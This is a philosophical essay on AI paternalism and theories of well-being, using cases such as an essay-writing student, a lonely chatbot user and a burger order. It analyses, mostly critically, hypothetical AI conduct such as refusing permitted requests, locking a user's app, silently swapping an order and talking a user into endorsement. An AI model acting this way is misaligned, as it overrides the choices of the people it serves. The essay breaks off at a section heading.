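Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ask Claude to consider a user's long-term well-being whenever it helps them, along with their immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards and autonomy, which includes the right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it as asked. If the programmer adds that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

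A more specific rule on reliance is that Claude should not encourage people to depend on it when that is not in their genuine interest. The test is whether they "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on it. A user who needs a piece of code may have no wish to learn programming, so Claude can just write it, but the case is different if the user has said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. A companion that followed these rules would talk to the lonely man tonight and might also ask about the choir.

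Askell and colleagues try to avoid imposing one idea of the good life by having Claude draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life. They say that people generally regard flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. They also warn that if Claude learned to recommend professional help whenever emotions came up, even when this did not serve the person, it might generalize into caring more about covering itself than about the person.

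The reflection test is gentler than a fixed list of goods, but it is not consent. It relies on a prediction of what someone would endorse after thinking it over, and under Dworkin's definition only actual consent removes the paternalism. Claude may also act when it can "reasonably infer" that dependence is not in a person's interest, even if the person has expressed no wish to change. If the student has never mentioned learning to write, the constitution gives Claude some reason to write her essay and some room to decide that she should practice. OpenAI's warning about models that privately decide what people really want applies if Claude decides she should practice, although Claude would come closer to heeding it if it asked her.

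Anthropic also uses the constitution to change what training rewards. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the document to write training data and to rank possible responses. A flattering answer can therefore rank low even if users would have liked it. This gives training a plentiful signal other than user approval, but the signal comes from a written judgment about what is good for people and doesn't measure how their lives went afterwards. The January 2026 version still appears to be current, since the copy on Anthropic's website in late November (Askell and colleagues) opened with nearly the same preface.

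### What opting in leaves unsettled

The paternalism objection is much weaker when the user has opted in. A student who has asked for an AI coach and knows what it does has no more reason to feel insulted by its questions than a runner has when her trainer tells her to do another lap.

But the company still designs the choice. Few people would turn down something called "well-being mode", and many would keep whichever mode was selected by default. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and how an interface presents options can steer users, and they want these design choices audited. An audit could measure how many more people choose the coach when the company renames it, but no name would be completely neutral.

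The right to override the coach creates a different difficulty. At half past six, the lonely man can switch from coach to concierge and keep talking. If the switch is instant, the coach can do little for him when he most needs it. If he has to wait an hour, choir practice will have started by then, but the company will be holding him to an earlier decision against his present wishes. He could agree to the delay in advance, as people do when they ask casinos to bar them. Anderson and colleagues do not propose this, and their promise that users can always switch modes seems to rule it out.

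Anderson and colleagues would let people who never opt in to a coach keep the ordinary assistant, which may flatter them. These users may have little reason to look for a coach, because an assistant that agrees with them can seem impartial.

Companies can serve users' long-term good without deciding how users should live. If a user asks whether he treated his brother badly, an honest answer gives him what he asked for, and he shouldn't have to choose a special mode to get one. A company that trains its assistant to flatter less is also correcting a bias it created. An assistant that notices a user asking the same anxious question for the tenth time can mention it once and offer a different approach, which leaves the decision with the user.

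These arguments offer little help to a man who asks no questions about his life, declines the offer and enjoys talking to his chatbot every night. The chatbot can be honest without bringing up his loneliness again. If its makers want it to keep trying, they can no longer appeal to his consent and need another justification for acting on their view of his good.

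## Objective goods without a license to impose them

They might justify this by saying that friendship is good for the man whether or not he wants it. People who hold the third position in this debate can accept that claim and still deny that it permits the chatbot to do anything. A doctor may be right that a patient should lose weight, for example, but that doesn't give the doctor a right to search his kitchen. On their view, an objective-list theorist may likewise be right about what makes a life go well without having said who may bring those things about, or how.

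Badhwar (2014), in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, holds that well-being is happiness in a life that is worthwhile by an objective standard. But she points out that no theory of well-being implies that we should promote anyone else's. Only a theory of ethics can imply that, and she expects a sensible one to give us reason to be wary of busybodies.

### From a good to a permission

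What a theory of welfare leaves out is a license to promote, the moral permission for a particular agent to bring about a good in someone's life by particular means. To get from "X is good for P" to "A may steer P toward X", someone has to add at least five premises:

1. A knows that X is good for P in particular, and not just for most people.
2. The means A has in mind would bring X about.
3. P gains more than P loses, counting lost time, lost pleasures and lost control.
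4. The steering breaches none of P's rights.
5. A has standing, meaning that P's good in this matter is A's business.

Any of these can be false in the lonely man's case even if friendship is good for people in general. He may have left the choir because his former wife sings in it. He may go, find that nobody speaks to him, and come home lonelier. A company that keeps his conversations may have a lot of information that would help settle such questions, but information does not settle questions of rights or standing. A neighbor may know how much you drink and be able to stop you with one call to your employer, and most people would still tell him to mind his own business.

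Standing matters most when an assistant only withholds its own help. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) imagines that Fatima is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' advice to wear earplugs. In one version, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home, which violates her property rights. In another, she can get to a concert only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. He seems to violate no right of hers, yet many people would call this paternalistic too.

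Groll argues that Rob wrongs her in both versions. He holds that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or overridingly for the sake of her own good, unless she authorizes someone else to do so. An assistant that refuses to write the student's essay for her own good is in the same position as Rob when the keys are his own. Groll's right covers that refusal, which Feinberg's right against interference did not clearly cover.

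Groll's account may seem too broad, since surprise parties and gifts also aim at someone else's good. Groll replies that we normally presume people have implicitly authorized such kindness, and that it becomes objectionable when we know they haven't, or don't care whether they have. On the same presumption, a chatbot could mention the choir to the man once, but not again after he says no. The argument is weaker on how far a company may rely on this presumption before anyone says no, because nearly every designer believes that users would welcome the design.

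Even defenders of hard paternalism add premises about when imposing a good is justified. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope argues for it on grounds of beneficence, but only where seven conditions all hold. He and an opponent could agree about which things are good for people and still disagree about how often those conditions are met.

### An offer and a refusal in numbers

A simple calculation can combine the premises about knowledge, means and downsides. Suppose the student asks the assistant to write her essay, and it can either offer to work through the thesis with her or refuse to write anything. The numbers below are invented, and the points are arbitrary units of welfare.

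| | Offer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that practice tonight is good for her | 70% | 70% |
| Gain if it is | 4 | 8 |
| Loss if it is not | 1 | 12 |
| Cost of interference, either way | 0.2 | 3 |
| Expected result | +2.3 | −1.0 |

The refusal has the larger gain because she cannot ignore it, while she may decline the offer. It also has the larger loss, because it could make her fail the course if she has spent the week nursing a sick parent and needs only to pass. The expected result is the gain times the chance of being right, minus the loss times the chance of being wrong, minus the harm of interfering. For the refusal, that is 5.6 − 3.6 − 3 = −1.0.

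On these numbers, an offer is worth making if the assistant has more than a 24% chance of being right. Refusing is better than simply writing the essay only above 75%, and better than making the offer only above 92%. A company that compares refusing only with writing the essay will therefore refuse too often, because the offer is better between 75% and 92%.

A rule with an expected result of −1.0 per essay has the same average for a million students as for one. But a company's mistakes are correlated across students. If a million tutors each judge their own student with 70% accuracy, about 300,000 students get the wrong treatment. If one company makes a single judgment for all million students with the same accuracy, there is a 30% chance that every student gets the wrong treatment.

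A shared mistake may also last longer. Suppose each student has three essays this term. A tutor who wrongly refuses to help with the first sees the result and stops refusing, while the company keeps its rule until the end of term. At the same 70%, refusing is worth +6 points per student when the tutor does it and −3 when the company does, even though neither knows more at the start. The value of the offer differs less, at about 7.6 points from the tutor and 6.9 from the company, because each wrong offer does little damage.

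A company could narrow the gap by testing a rule on a small group first, and it may see patterns that no single tutor would. But it would have to measure whether students were better off, which is harder than counting how many came back.

The sum also leaves out rights and standing. Someone who thinks the student has a right to decide badly will not accept that a score of +3 justifies a refusal, just as a homeowner will not accept that a thief's greater need justifies a theft.

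### Paternalism without an objective list

The company that locked the man's app on Friday evenings could have done so without believing in an objective list of goods, because a theory that bases welfare on desires can also be used to justify overriding someone's choice. Suppose the makers of the burger assistant accept the philosopher Peter Railton's theory that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they had full and vivid information about their situation and made no errors of reasoning. They predict that the customer would want the smaller meal if he fully understood what saturated fat does, so they override his choice and swap his order.

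Nobody is fully informed, so anyone who acts on such a theory has to guess what a better-informed version of the customer would say. The more this imagined person differs from the actual customer, the less weight the customer's own order gets.

Sarah Conly goes further and defends coercion in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Xian and Mao explain in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) that Conly measures welfare by how well people satisfy their own desires. She would let the state force people to do what serves their goals, but not make them live in ways that officials consider valuable. The handbook entry *Perfectionism and paternalism* (2018) likewise stresses that not all state paternalism is perfectionist, although one type has a distinctively perfectionist rationale.

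The thought that people can be wrong about their own good makes paternalism tempting. Objective-list theories and informed-desire theories both allow for such mistakes. A theory on which people benefit whenever they get what they actually want leaves less room for error, but people can still be wrong about how to get what they want. For example, a man who wants to lose weight may order a salad that has more calories than he thinks.

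### Arneson and the pressure toward hard paternalism

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks that objectivism and paternalism go naturally together, and his own views have moved toward both. He once held that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's considered preferences. A 2005 commentary on his work notes that he also defended a stricter antipaternalism than Feinberg's.

According to Xian and Mao, several problems changed Arneson's mind about welfare. One was John Rawls's example of a talented man who wants only to count blades of grass. If welfare is getting what you want, this man could be living the best possible life for him. Another was that people want things that have little to do with their own lives, such as a stranger's recovery from an illness. By the time of *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, first published in 1999, Arneson held that wanting or enjoying something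 is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to benefit you.

An objective account of welfare weakens one defense against interference. If welfare consists in satisfying your actual preferences, anyone who overrides them reduces your welfare. But if it consists in friendship and knowledge, not wanting something does not show that you would be worse off for having it. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (Arneson, 2005) adds that subjectivism made Feinberg's view easier to accept. If people's good is only the satisfaction of their desires, it may not matter enough to outweigh a right. It is harder to insist that the right always outweighs their good if they stand to lose something truly worth having.

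Arneson includes autonomy among the main components of a good life, but he accepts some coercive paternalism because he thinks that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad can improve anyone's life". He argues that no right against paternalism can be absolute, because breaches of it differ so much in size. A seat-belt law barely affects drivers' control over their lives, whereas a theocracy that dictates nearly every choice removes most of it. He thinks it would be fanatical to rule out a slight intrusion when the benefit to the person is enormous.

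Arneson also argues that Feinberg's comparison with a sovereign state undermines Feinberg's own position. A country stays sovereign even when it bases its economic policy on delusions, so personal sovereignty should protect foolish choices made in ignorance as well as informed ones. Feinberg allows interference with choices that are not voluntary enough, so he has given up part of the ideal of personal sovereignty. Arneson doubts that voluntariness can be so important, because a fully voluntary choice can still be a disaster.

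Arneson's hardest case is Tom, a competent young man who wants to end his life over a passing disappointment, such as someone else adopting the rabbit he had hoped to take home. Tom knows he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg's principle protects it. Arneson finds this unacceptable and argues that people have a duty not to throw away the opportunity of a worthwhile life, though he thinks that duty weakens when illness has left little but pain. *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005) replies that this proposal fits our intuitions about such cases but requires an "ideal-regarding" concept of a person's interests, one that measures them by an ideal as well as by what the person cares about. Tom's case also shows little about essays and choirs, where far less is at stake and people can usually change course.

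Arneson's argument from fairness applies more directly to them. Some people choose well because of their genes and upbringing, and a ban on paternalism does them almost no harm. Others choose badly even when they choose voluntarily, and tend to have worse lives. Arneson calls antipaternalism an "ideology of the good choosers" because it protects the first group's freedom at the second group's expense. An assistant that never steers anyone may be most comfortable for users who need no steering. But someone would have to sort adults into good and bad choosers, and Quong found that kind of judgment insulting.

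Arneson accepts limits on state interference, and Xian and Mao find three in his work: interference damages autonomy, laws are too blunt to fit each person, and publicly marking people as bad choosers makes them feel inferior. The last two apply differently to an AI assistant. It can adapt to each user, so it need not be as blunt as a law, but doing so means singling people out. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that general laws reduce the risk of stigma because they discriminate less, although they can still give citizens reason to suspect that policymakers look down on them. A private conversation avoids public embarrassment, but a user may still feel inferior if he learns that only he was advised to eat more vegetables.

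Xian and Mao doubt that Arneson can consistently appeal to autonomy, which he defines as pursuing goals that a person has adopted after reflection. If the student has thought about it and decided that writing well has no place in her life, forcing her to practice damages her autonomy, a good on his list, because of her attitude. They conclude that his theory relies on the attitudes he had excluded. They would revise it so that a good does not benefit someone who would reject it after clear-headed reflection, which is a weak form of the endorsement constraint.

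Arneson has a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency. A list can include goods that involve attitudes, such as pleasure or the pursuit of one's own aims, without making those attitudes a condition for everything else on it. But autonomy is then weighed against other goods, and the limit on paternalism depends on how much weight it gets. In the student's sum, autonomy is part of the 3 points deducted for interference. If the deduction were 8, refusing would gain nothing even if the assistant were certain to be right, and the list gives no basis for choosing between 3 and 8.

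### Working from people's own values

Badhwar resists the pressure that Arneson accepts. She says that people can promote someone's well-being by supporting that person's own permissible aims. She thinks imposing values is self-defeating, because a value benefits someone only once they find it attractive enough to make it part of their own life. Her account of well-being also centers on two traits that nobody can impose on anyone, thinking for oneself and caring about the truth. Other people can set an example, try to persuade, or help create conditions in which these traits develop.

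Her argument about imposition depends on a claim that Arneson rejects, that a good must win a person's approval before it benefits them. Her argument about the two traits depends on which goods she lists. It would not protect the burger customer from someone whose list included health, since a smaller meal could improve his health even if he resented it. Her separation of welfare from ethics holds for any list, but it gives limited protection because most people believe in some duty to help others, and a paternalist can appeal to that duty.

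In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose a rule that does not depend on which theory of welfare is true. They assume that governments may sometimes aim at citizens' well-being and ask whose conception of well-being policymakers should use. Their answer, "pragmatic subjectivism", is that respect for persons requires policymakers to promote what the people affected see as good for themselves. That means pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. An official could be convinced of an objective-list theory and still follow this rule when making policy.

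They count people's values, not every passing preference. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) draw a similar line for AI systems, between a person's considered life plan and the other preferences people sometimes act on, such as a strong desire of the moment. Acting on such a preference is harmless when someone picks a pencil, but London and Heidari regard it as a breakdown of agency when a momentous choice goes against the person's considered values.

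On this approach, the chatbot's makers would need to know what the lonely man values. Mentioning the choir serves his own conception of his good if he thinks a good life has friends in it, but not if he has always prized solitude, whatever an objective list contains. If the makers infer his values from his chats, they may use those inferences to override what he says he wants, so asking him is safer.

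Badhwar objects to the general approach on two grounds. A state cannot run a different well-being policy for each citizen, so it will favor some conceptions of well-being over others. And some people's values, such as a wish to discriminate against certain groups, are not worth supporting. Her first objection has less force against an assistant, which can encourage one user to practice the violin and leave another to his crosswords. Her second objection remains, but an assistant can refuse to help with discrimination because it harms other people, without judging whether the discriminator's own life is going well.

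### Options in place of outcomes

Another way to promote objective goods without imposing them is to give people the chance to have them and let them decide. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum distinguish functionings from capabilities. Functionings are the things a person actually is or does, such as being well fed or having friends. Capabilities are a person's real opportunities to achieve them. Someone who is fasting and someone who cannot afford food both go hungry, but only the one fasting has the capability to be well fed.

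London and Heidari turn the distinction into a model of how AI can help people. They write a person's functionings as *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *x* is the resources the person uses, *s* is social conditions, *c* is personal characteristics such as eyesight or literacy, and *f* is the way the person uses the resources. An older woman can read library books if she can reach a library that admits her and she knows how to read. Her freedom, *Q*, is the set of all functionings she could achieve by choosing different resources or using them differently.

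London and Heidari define a person's "real freedom", *Q*\*, as only those possible lives in *Q* that reach a minimum level of every basic capability. They draw on Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, which includes bodily health, affiliation and play. If a person has at least one such option, an interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it leaves them at least one. A system could meet this condition while removing most of someone's acceptable options, so London and Heidari also protect people's considered life plans.

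Capability theories do not require anyone to use the freedoms they value. A person who is able to take time off may still choose to work long hours because the work is fulfilling, and respect for that life plan counts against forcing a holiday on them. Similarly, an assistant can find out when a choir meets, help a lonely man write to the conductor and look up the last bus home. If he then stays in, he has turned down the functioning of singing with others but kept the capability to do so.

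Rutger Claassen argues in *Capability Paternalism* (2014) that capability theorists cannot fully live up to this reply. They say that governments should normally promote capabilities and promote functionings only in exceptional cases. Claassen uses the exceptions that Nussbaum herself allows to derive five categories in which a capability theorist can hardly avoid promoting functionings. Some of these categories tend to expand, so promoting functionings could stop being exceptional.

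The student shows how this can happen. People develop and keep the ability to write by writing. London and Heidari treat a person's characteristics as fixed during a single choice, but they agree that repeated actions change them over time. An assistant that writes one essay for her barely changes her ability, but if it writes all of them for three years, she may graduate less able to write than when she arrived. Anyone who wants to protect her capability therefore has a reason to get her to write, which is a functioning. The man's capability for friendship may also depend on use, because old friends eventually stop calling.

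According to Claassen, how far the expansion goes depends on how many capabilities count as basic, how much responsibility people bear for losing one, and how high the thresholds are. If the threshold for writing is the ability to write a clear letter to a landlord, the student probably meets it and can leave her essays to the assistant, but if it is the ability to write a sustained argument, she may have to practice. A theorist who sets every threshold high will have reasons to supervise most of what a person does.

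His argument concerns governments, which can compel people, whereas an assistant can encourage practice by offering to help with a first paragraph. The argument does not directly support refusing the student. But it shows that a company cannot always avoid the charge of paternalism by saying it only keeps users' options open. If the student turns down the offer every time, the company must either let her skill decline or override her wishes. To justify overriding them, it would still have to show that it is right about her, that a refusal would make her write instead of sending her to another chatbot, and that her education is its business.

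## Whether a good keeps its value when it is imposed

Suppose a company's AI refuses to write a student's essay, she writes a decent one herself, and she still thinks the evening was wasted. Some philosophers would say she has gained nothing, because a good does not improve the life of someone who sees no value in it. They call this claim the endorsement constraint. If it is true, a company that pushes users toward goods they reject does them no good, and critics can object without appealing to rights or standing.

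### A bonus or a condition

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher and a different person from the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism, drew the contrast behind this debate in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990). On the additive view, achievements and friendships have a value of their own, and a person's endorsement adds to it. On the constitutive view, they do not in themselves make her life better unless she endorses them. If *v* is the value of a good, *b* is the bonus for endorsing it, and *e* is 1 when the person endorses it and 0 when she does not, then:

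- Additive view: benefit = *v* + *b* × *e*
- Constitutive view: benefit = *v* × *e*

On the additive view, finishing an essay might be worth 10 points to a student, and endorsing it another 5. If she is made to finish it while thinking it pointless, she still gains the 10 points, which a paternalist can weigh against the harm of overruling her. On the constitutive view, she gains nothing unless she endorses the work, so the paternalist has no benefit to weigh against that harm.

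Ronald Dworkin preferred the constitutive view. He imagined a misanthrope whom other people love but who thinks their love worthless, and he held that this love does not make the misanthrope's life better. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka used the idea to argue against government policies that override people's beliefs about value. He wrote, "My life only goes better if I am leading it from the inside" (quoted in Sládeček 2021, *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*), and concluded that such policies are self-defeating.

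Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, replied that this conclusion needs a very strong premise. Kymlicka is right about governments if a good has no value without endorsement. But if endorsement is necessary only for a good to have its highest value, an activity someone dislikes can still do more for them than one they like. For example, an unendorsed essay worth 10 points beats an evening of television worth 3 plus a bonus of 5 for endorsement. Hurka thinks the strong premise is absurd, and Sládeček supports this with the example of Kafka, who thought too little of his own writing to want it published. But the greatness of Kafka's novels does not show that writing them was good for him, and the endorsement constraint concerns only what is good for the person.

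### Benefits that people never endorse

Arneson tries to close that gap with a case that *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* describes. Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value, because she has accepted "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" without thinking about it. Arneson says the poem still makes her life better. He answers the objection that the poem is good but does not benefit her by comparing two lives that differ only in whether they contain the poem. He thinks most people would say the life with the poem is better for Samantha.

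Arneson thinks the constraint seems true because people usually get more out of things they value. Someone who cares about poetry, for example, will write more of it and enjoy it more. He thinks defenders of the constraint mistake this generalization about psychology for a truth about what value is.

In another version, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but as a Stoic she believes that emotional attachments make a life worse. She neither endorses the relationship nor wants it, and she gets plenty of pleasure from other things. Arneson finds it implausible that the relationship doesn't benefit her. Ronald Dworkin drew the opposite conclusion about the misanthrope, whose case is similar. But Samantha returns the love and the misanthrope apparently does not, so someone could accept both verdicts if they think love benefits only people who return it.

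Defenders of the constraint may suspect that anyone so detached from the good things in her life would be miserable. Arneson answered in 1999 that an objective list can include enjoyment and can require a minimum of satisfaction before a life counts as good overall. In *Description of Research*, he says he is now inclined toward a bare list without such thresholds. That list still includes enjoyment, but a joyless life with enough knowledge and achievement could count as good, which makes the suspicion harder to dismiss.

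The poem case also depends on Samantha having a bad reason. Xian and Mao accept Arneson's verdict on her because, under "conditional objectivism", their revision of his theory, a good loses its value only for someone who rejects it after clear reflection. The table shows how the three views apply to the essay.

| The student's attitude | Additive | Constitutive | Conditional objectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
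| Endorses the work | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not care either way | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects it for a confused reason | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects it after clear reflection | 10 | 0 | 0 |

To tell the last two rows apart, Xian and Mao propose looking only at how the person reached her judgment and ignoring whether she has the right values, because a test for right values would reintroduce the objective list. They admit that many cases will be unclear. A company would also have practical difficulty telling the rows apart, since a student who types "I don't care about writing, just do it" could belong in any of the last three.

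### Endorsement that comes later

Critics also object that, even if the constraint is true, it permits a good deal of paternalism toward people who will be grateful for it, because endorsement can come after the interference. Ronald Dworkin accepted this in part, since a child whose parents make her practice an instrument may later agree that it improved her life. But he insisted that the endorsement be genuine, which rules out hypnosis, brainwashing and frightening people into a change of mind. *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2009), a critique of his position, calls his limits on such endorsement arbitrary.

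A paternalist who accepts the constitutive view therefore has to predict whether the person will come to endorse the good. Suppose writing the essay is worth 10 points to the student if she comes to endorse the work and nothing if she doesn't, and that refusing to help her does 3 points of harm either way. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance that she will endorse the work is above 30%. A company that has watched a million students could estimate that chance fairly well. The constraint therefore gives users much less protection from a company that can predict what they will come to value than from one that can't.

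The forecast is useful only if the later endorsement is evidence of the good's value. A student might come to value writing because she has discovered what it is like to work out an argument, or because people tend to think well of whatever they have put effort into. If half of the endorsements have the second cause and are discounted, the company needs 60% of students to say they are glad before refusing breaks even.

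An assistant could also talk a user into the endorsement. A companion chatbot might spend a year telling the lonely man how much singing would suit him, then treat his new enthusiasm as permission to lock the app on choir nights. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree*, an essay on AI and flourishing, raises a similar problem about systems that learn people's values from their behavior. If earlier recommendations shaped that behavior, the system is learning from wants that people never fully endorsed.

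Some endorsements should count even if someone else helped to bring them about. Parents, teachers and laws shape nearly everyone's convictions, and *Liberalism and Paternalism* criticizes Ronald Dworkin for paying too little attention to how many of those convictions are unreflective. Sládeček suggests a better standard, which accepts influence on what people endorse if it involves no manipulation or deceit and if they can say that they changed their minds about what they value in the light of new evidence. If the student could have finished the same term still saying that essays are pointless, her saying that they are worthwhile is some evidence that writing is good for her.

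### The achievement in an essay

Some goods partly consist of things that only the person who has them can supply. Achievement is the clearest example. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford analyzes an achievement as a process that leads to a product. The process must be difficult, meaning it takes considerable effort from the person. The person must also bring about the product competently, which requires some understanding of how their actions lead to it.

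If the assistant writes the essay, the student has met neither condition. She may deserve some credit for a clever prompt, but not for the argument. The assistant can also undermine the achievement when she writes the text herself. If it dictates the thesis and tells her what each paragraph should do, she may struggle over every sentence without understanding why the argument works. If it only corrects her spelling, she still does the difficult part herself.

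Neither of Bradford's conditions requires that the person want to do the thing. A student who writes a hard essay well because the assistant refused to write it for her has, on Bradford's account, achieved something she never chose to attempt. Someone who thinks an achievement must be a success in one's own aims would disagree, because her aim was to pass. On either account, the assistant can only give her an opportunity to achieve something, because it cannot make her try and she may hand in a careless essay.

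Forced practice can still lead to an achievement that is fully the person's own. A woman whose parents made her play scales at eight may decide at twenty to learn a Schubert sonata. Her parents imposed a skill, but she chose the sonata, and the difficulty and competence are hers too, so even the constitutive view can count the achievement. That view can also accept that the scales were useful, since it applies only to what is good in itself and the scales were a means. But she might equally have quit piano for good at fifteen, and then she would have lost several years of afternoons to practice.

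Sládeček defends compulsory schooling on the grounds that pupils come to see why activities they did not at first value are worthwhile, and learn of options they would not have met at home. But this defense relies on children's limited experience, and a university student has written essays before and knows roughly what another would involve. For adults, the better evidence comes from people who agreed to try something. In *The Desirability of the Good*, Reichlin (2025) describes people who avoid a project out of laziness or fear of failure and find, once they decide to attempt it, that having a project of their own makes their lives better. This gives an assistant a reason to persuade the student to try a first paragraph, but less support for refusing the student's request, because the people Reichlin describes made the decision themselves.

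### Friendship, autonomy, knowledge and health

A friendship requires two people to choose it. If the company locks the man's app, he may go to choir out of boredom, but nobody there has to like him. If the company paid one of the tenors to sit with him at the break, he would have someone to talk to and perhaps a pleasant evening, but not a friend. Someone else can impose contact, and if he and the tenor come to like each other without payment, their friendship is real regardless of how he got to the rehearsal, just as people make real friends among colleagues their employer picked.

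The man does not have to think friendship valuable for this to happen. The example of Stoic Samantha shows that people can love someone while holding a theory that love is worthless. Friendship requires affection and concern for the other person, which are different from approval of friendship. Reichlin adds that shy people often don't want friends until someone persuades them to try, and that people can overlook how much their ties to parents or siblings contribute to their lives until a conversation makes them realize it.

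Autonomy is the good that interference most easily destroys, though how easily depends on the definition. The philosopher Joseph Raz says it consists of suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. An assistant can improve a user's abilities and options, but doing so by force reduces the user's independence. If a chatbot refuses to tell a woman whether to leave her husband, so that she will decide for herself, it may strengthen her judgment. But the refusal reduces her autonomy as Arneson defines it if it frustrates a goal she adopted after reflection, such as getting an outside opinion.

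Limiting people's autonomy now may give them more of it later, as it does when a school teaches a reluctant child to read. This seems harder to justify for adults, who already have most of the abilities that such teaching develops. And if a company always expects the gain to come later, it may never have to show that the gain occurred.

Knowledge can keep its value when imposed better than autonomy can. A man who overhears the calorie count of his burger knows it, whether or not he wanted to. Xian and Mao point out that people can acquire knowledge without being aware of it, whereas autonomy as Arneson defines it includes an attitude. But nobody can make a person pay attention, and a student who resents a lesson may remember the date of a treaty without grasping why anyone signed it. Understanding takes effort, so it is more like an achievement. Not every fact is likely to benefit the person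 who knows it, either, and Rice lists only "meaningful" knowledge among the goods.

Health is the good whose value depends least on what the person thinks of it. If the burger customer eats smaller meals for a year because the assistant kept swapping his order, his blood pressure may fall even if he complains every day. Reichlin observes that we take no ordinary pleasure in being healthy and often notice health only when we lose it. This fits the constitutive view if health is only a means to other things. He need not endorse health itself, because a healthier heart gives him more years for whatever he does endorse. Overruling him still harms him, though, and he may still buy fries elsewhere.

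*The Model and the Tree* argues that people have to author their own flourishing and that nobody can optimize it from outside. Its test for a technology is whether it extends a person's own deliberation, as a map does, or replaces it. The argument is right about autonomy and largely right about achievement, but it is too strong as a claim about everything that makes a life go well. A vaccine given to an unwilling four-year-old still protects her at forty. A company could accept the claim where it holds and still have a case for promoting health, but it would have to defend that case on other grounds.

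### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose a man agrees that singing with other people is worthwhile and goes to a choir every Thursday, but feels nothing. Many philosophers doubt that the choir is doing him any good. Railton, whose theory ties a person's good to what they would want with full information, wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if that good could fail to engage them even when they were rational and aware. Philosophers usually call this requirement the resonance constraint, and it is the basis of one of the most common objections to objective-list theories.

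Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that the alienation objection to objectivism conflates several claims. One is that only people's own evaluations can make something good for them. Objectivists deny this, so it cannot serve as an argument against them. Another is that people cannot be alienated from what benefits them. Alwood replies with the example of John, who believes that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. John often satisfies his ordinary desires but insists that this does not benefit him. A desire theorist has to say that John is mistaken about his own good and alienated from it. Every theory must allow for people like John, so alienation is no special problem for objectivists.

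Alwood accepts that nothing is good in itself for people unless they have some positive feeling about it. Objectivists can agree, either by holding that pleasure is good whatever one's attitude toward it or by including good feeling in every item on their list of goods. Friendship, for instance, normally involves enjoying the friend's company. Simple desire theories fit this requirement less well, because a person's desire can be fulfilled without that person ever finding out.

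This requirement would restrict an AI company differently from Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint. If the man goes to choir under protest and calls it silly but enjoys the singing, he meets Alwood's condition but not Dworkin's. If he thinks choirs are worthwhile but feels nothing when he sings, he meets only Dworkin's. A company that accepted Alwood's condition could interfere with people who disapprove, as long as they enjoyed the result. The condition also does little to distinguish friends from the chatbot, since the man feels good every night when he talks to it.

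Many objectivists reject the requirement of feeling. John Finnis, a philosopher of law, held that taking part in a basic good can be worthwhile even when it is emotionally dry. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that people who want to accomplish something want more than a sense of accomplishment. Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which gives its users perfect illusions of success, raises the same difficulty. Reichlin similarly thinks that health benefits people who never notice it. Alwood could reply that unnoticed health is a means to feeling well, but that reply does not work for a scientist whose theory turns out to be true after she has stopped caring about it. Philosophers who think her life went better for it will not accept that feeling is necessary.

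### What would settle the dispute

The open questions about health are mostly empirical. Researchers could follow people whose meals an assistant had changed against their wishes, measuring their blood pressure and recording what they ate elsewhere. Only someone who thinks health is good in itself would also need to ask whether it benefits people who don't endorse it. For knowledge, a test a year later would show what people retained from lessons they did not want, but not whether knowing it made them better off. Researchers have little evidence on that question except comparisons like Arneson's, between two lives that differ only in the unwanted knowledge, and people may judge those differently.

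We can't say what the student gained from an essay she was made to write until philosophers decide whether an achievement must serve the person's own aims. It is easier to find out whether she later made the practice her own. Once the assistant stops refusing to write for students, researchers could count how many choose to write something difficult themselves. Trials of AI tutors that measure only test scores don't show this. For friendship, researchers could ask both people, some months after the app stopped pushing them together, whether they still want to see each other. For autonomy, they could check whether people make more of their own decisions after the interference ends, though Raz and Arneson would look for different signs of autonomy.

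An experiment could also test how far to trust people who say they are glad they were made to do something. Researchers could randomly assign reluctant students to a term of compulsory writing or compulsory chess. If both groups ended up equally grateful, their gratitude would be weak evidence of the value of writing.

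## Whether lists of goods record their authors' tastes

Even if a good keeps its value when someone imposes it, a company still has to decide which goods to promote. A critic who calls a list elitist, such as the one with chamber music but no karaoke, may be making any of three claims:

- The origin claim is that the authors' class or culture explains why these items are on the list.
- The falsity claim is that the list is wrong, because it includes things that do not benefit everyone or leaves out things that do.
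- The ranking claim is that anyone who acts on the list treats some people's lives as worse than others.

### What a list's origin can show

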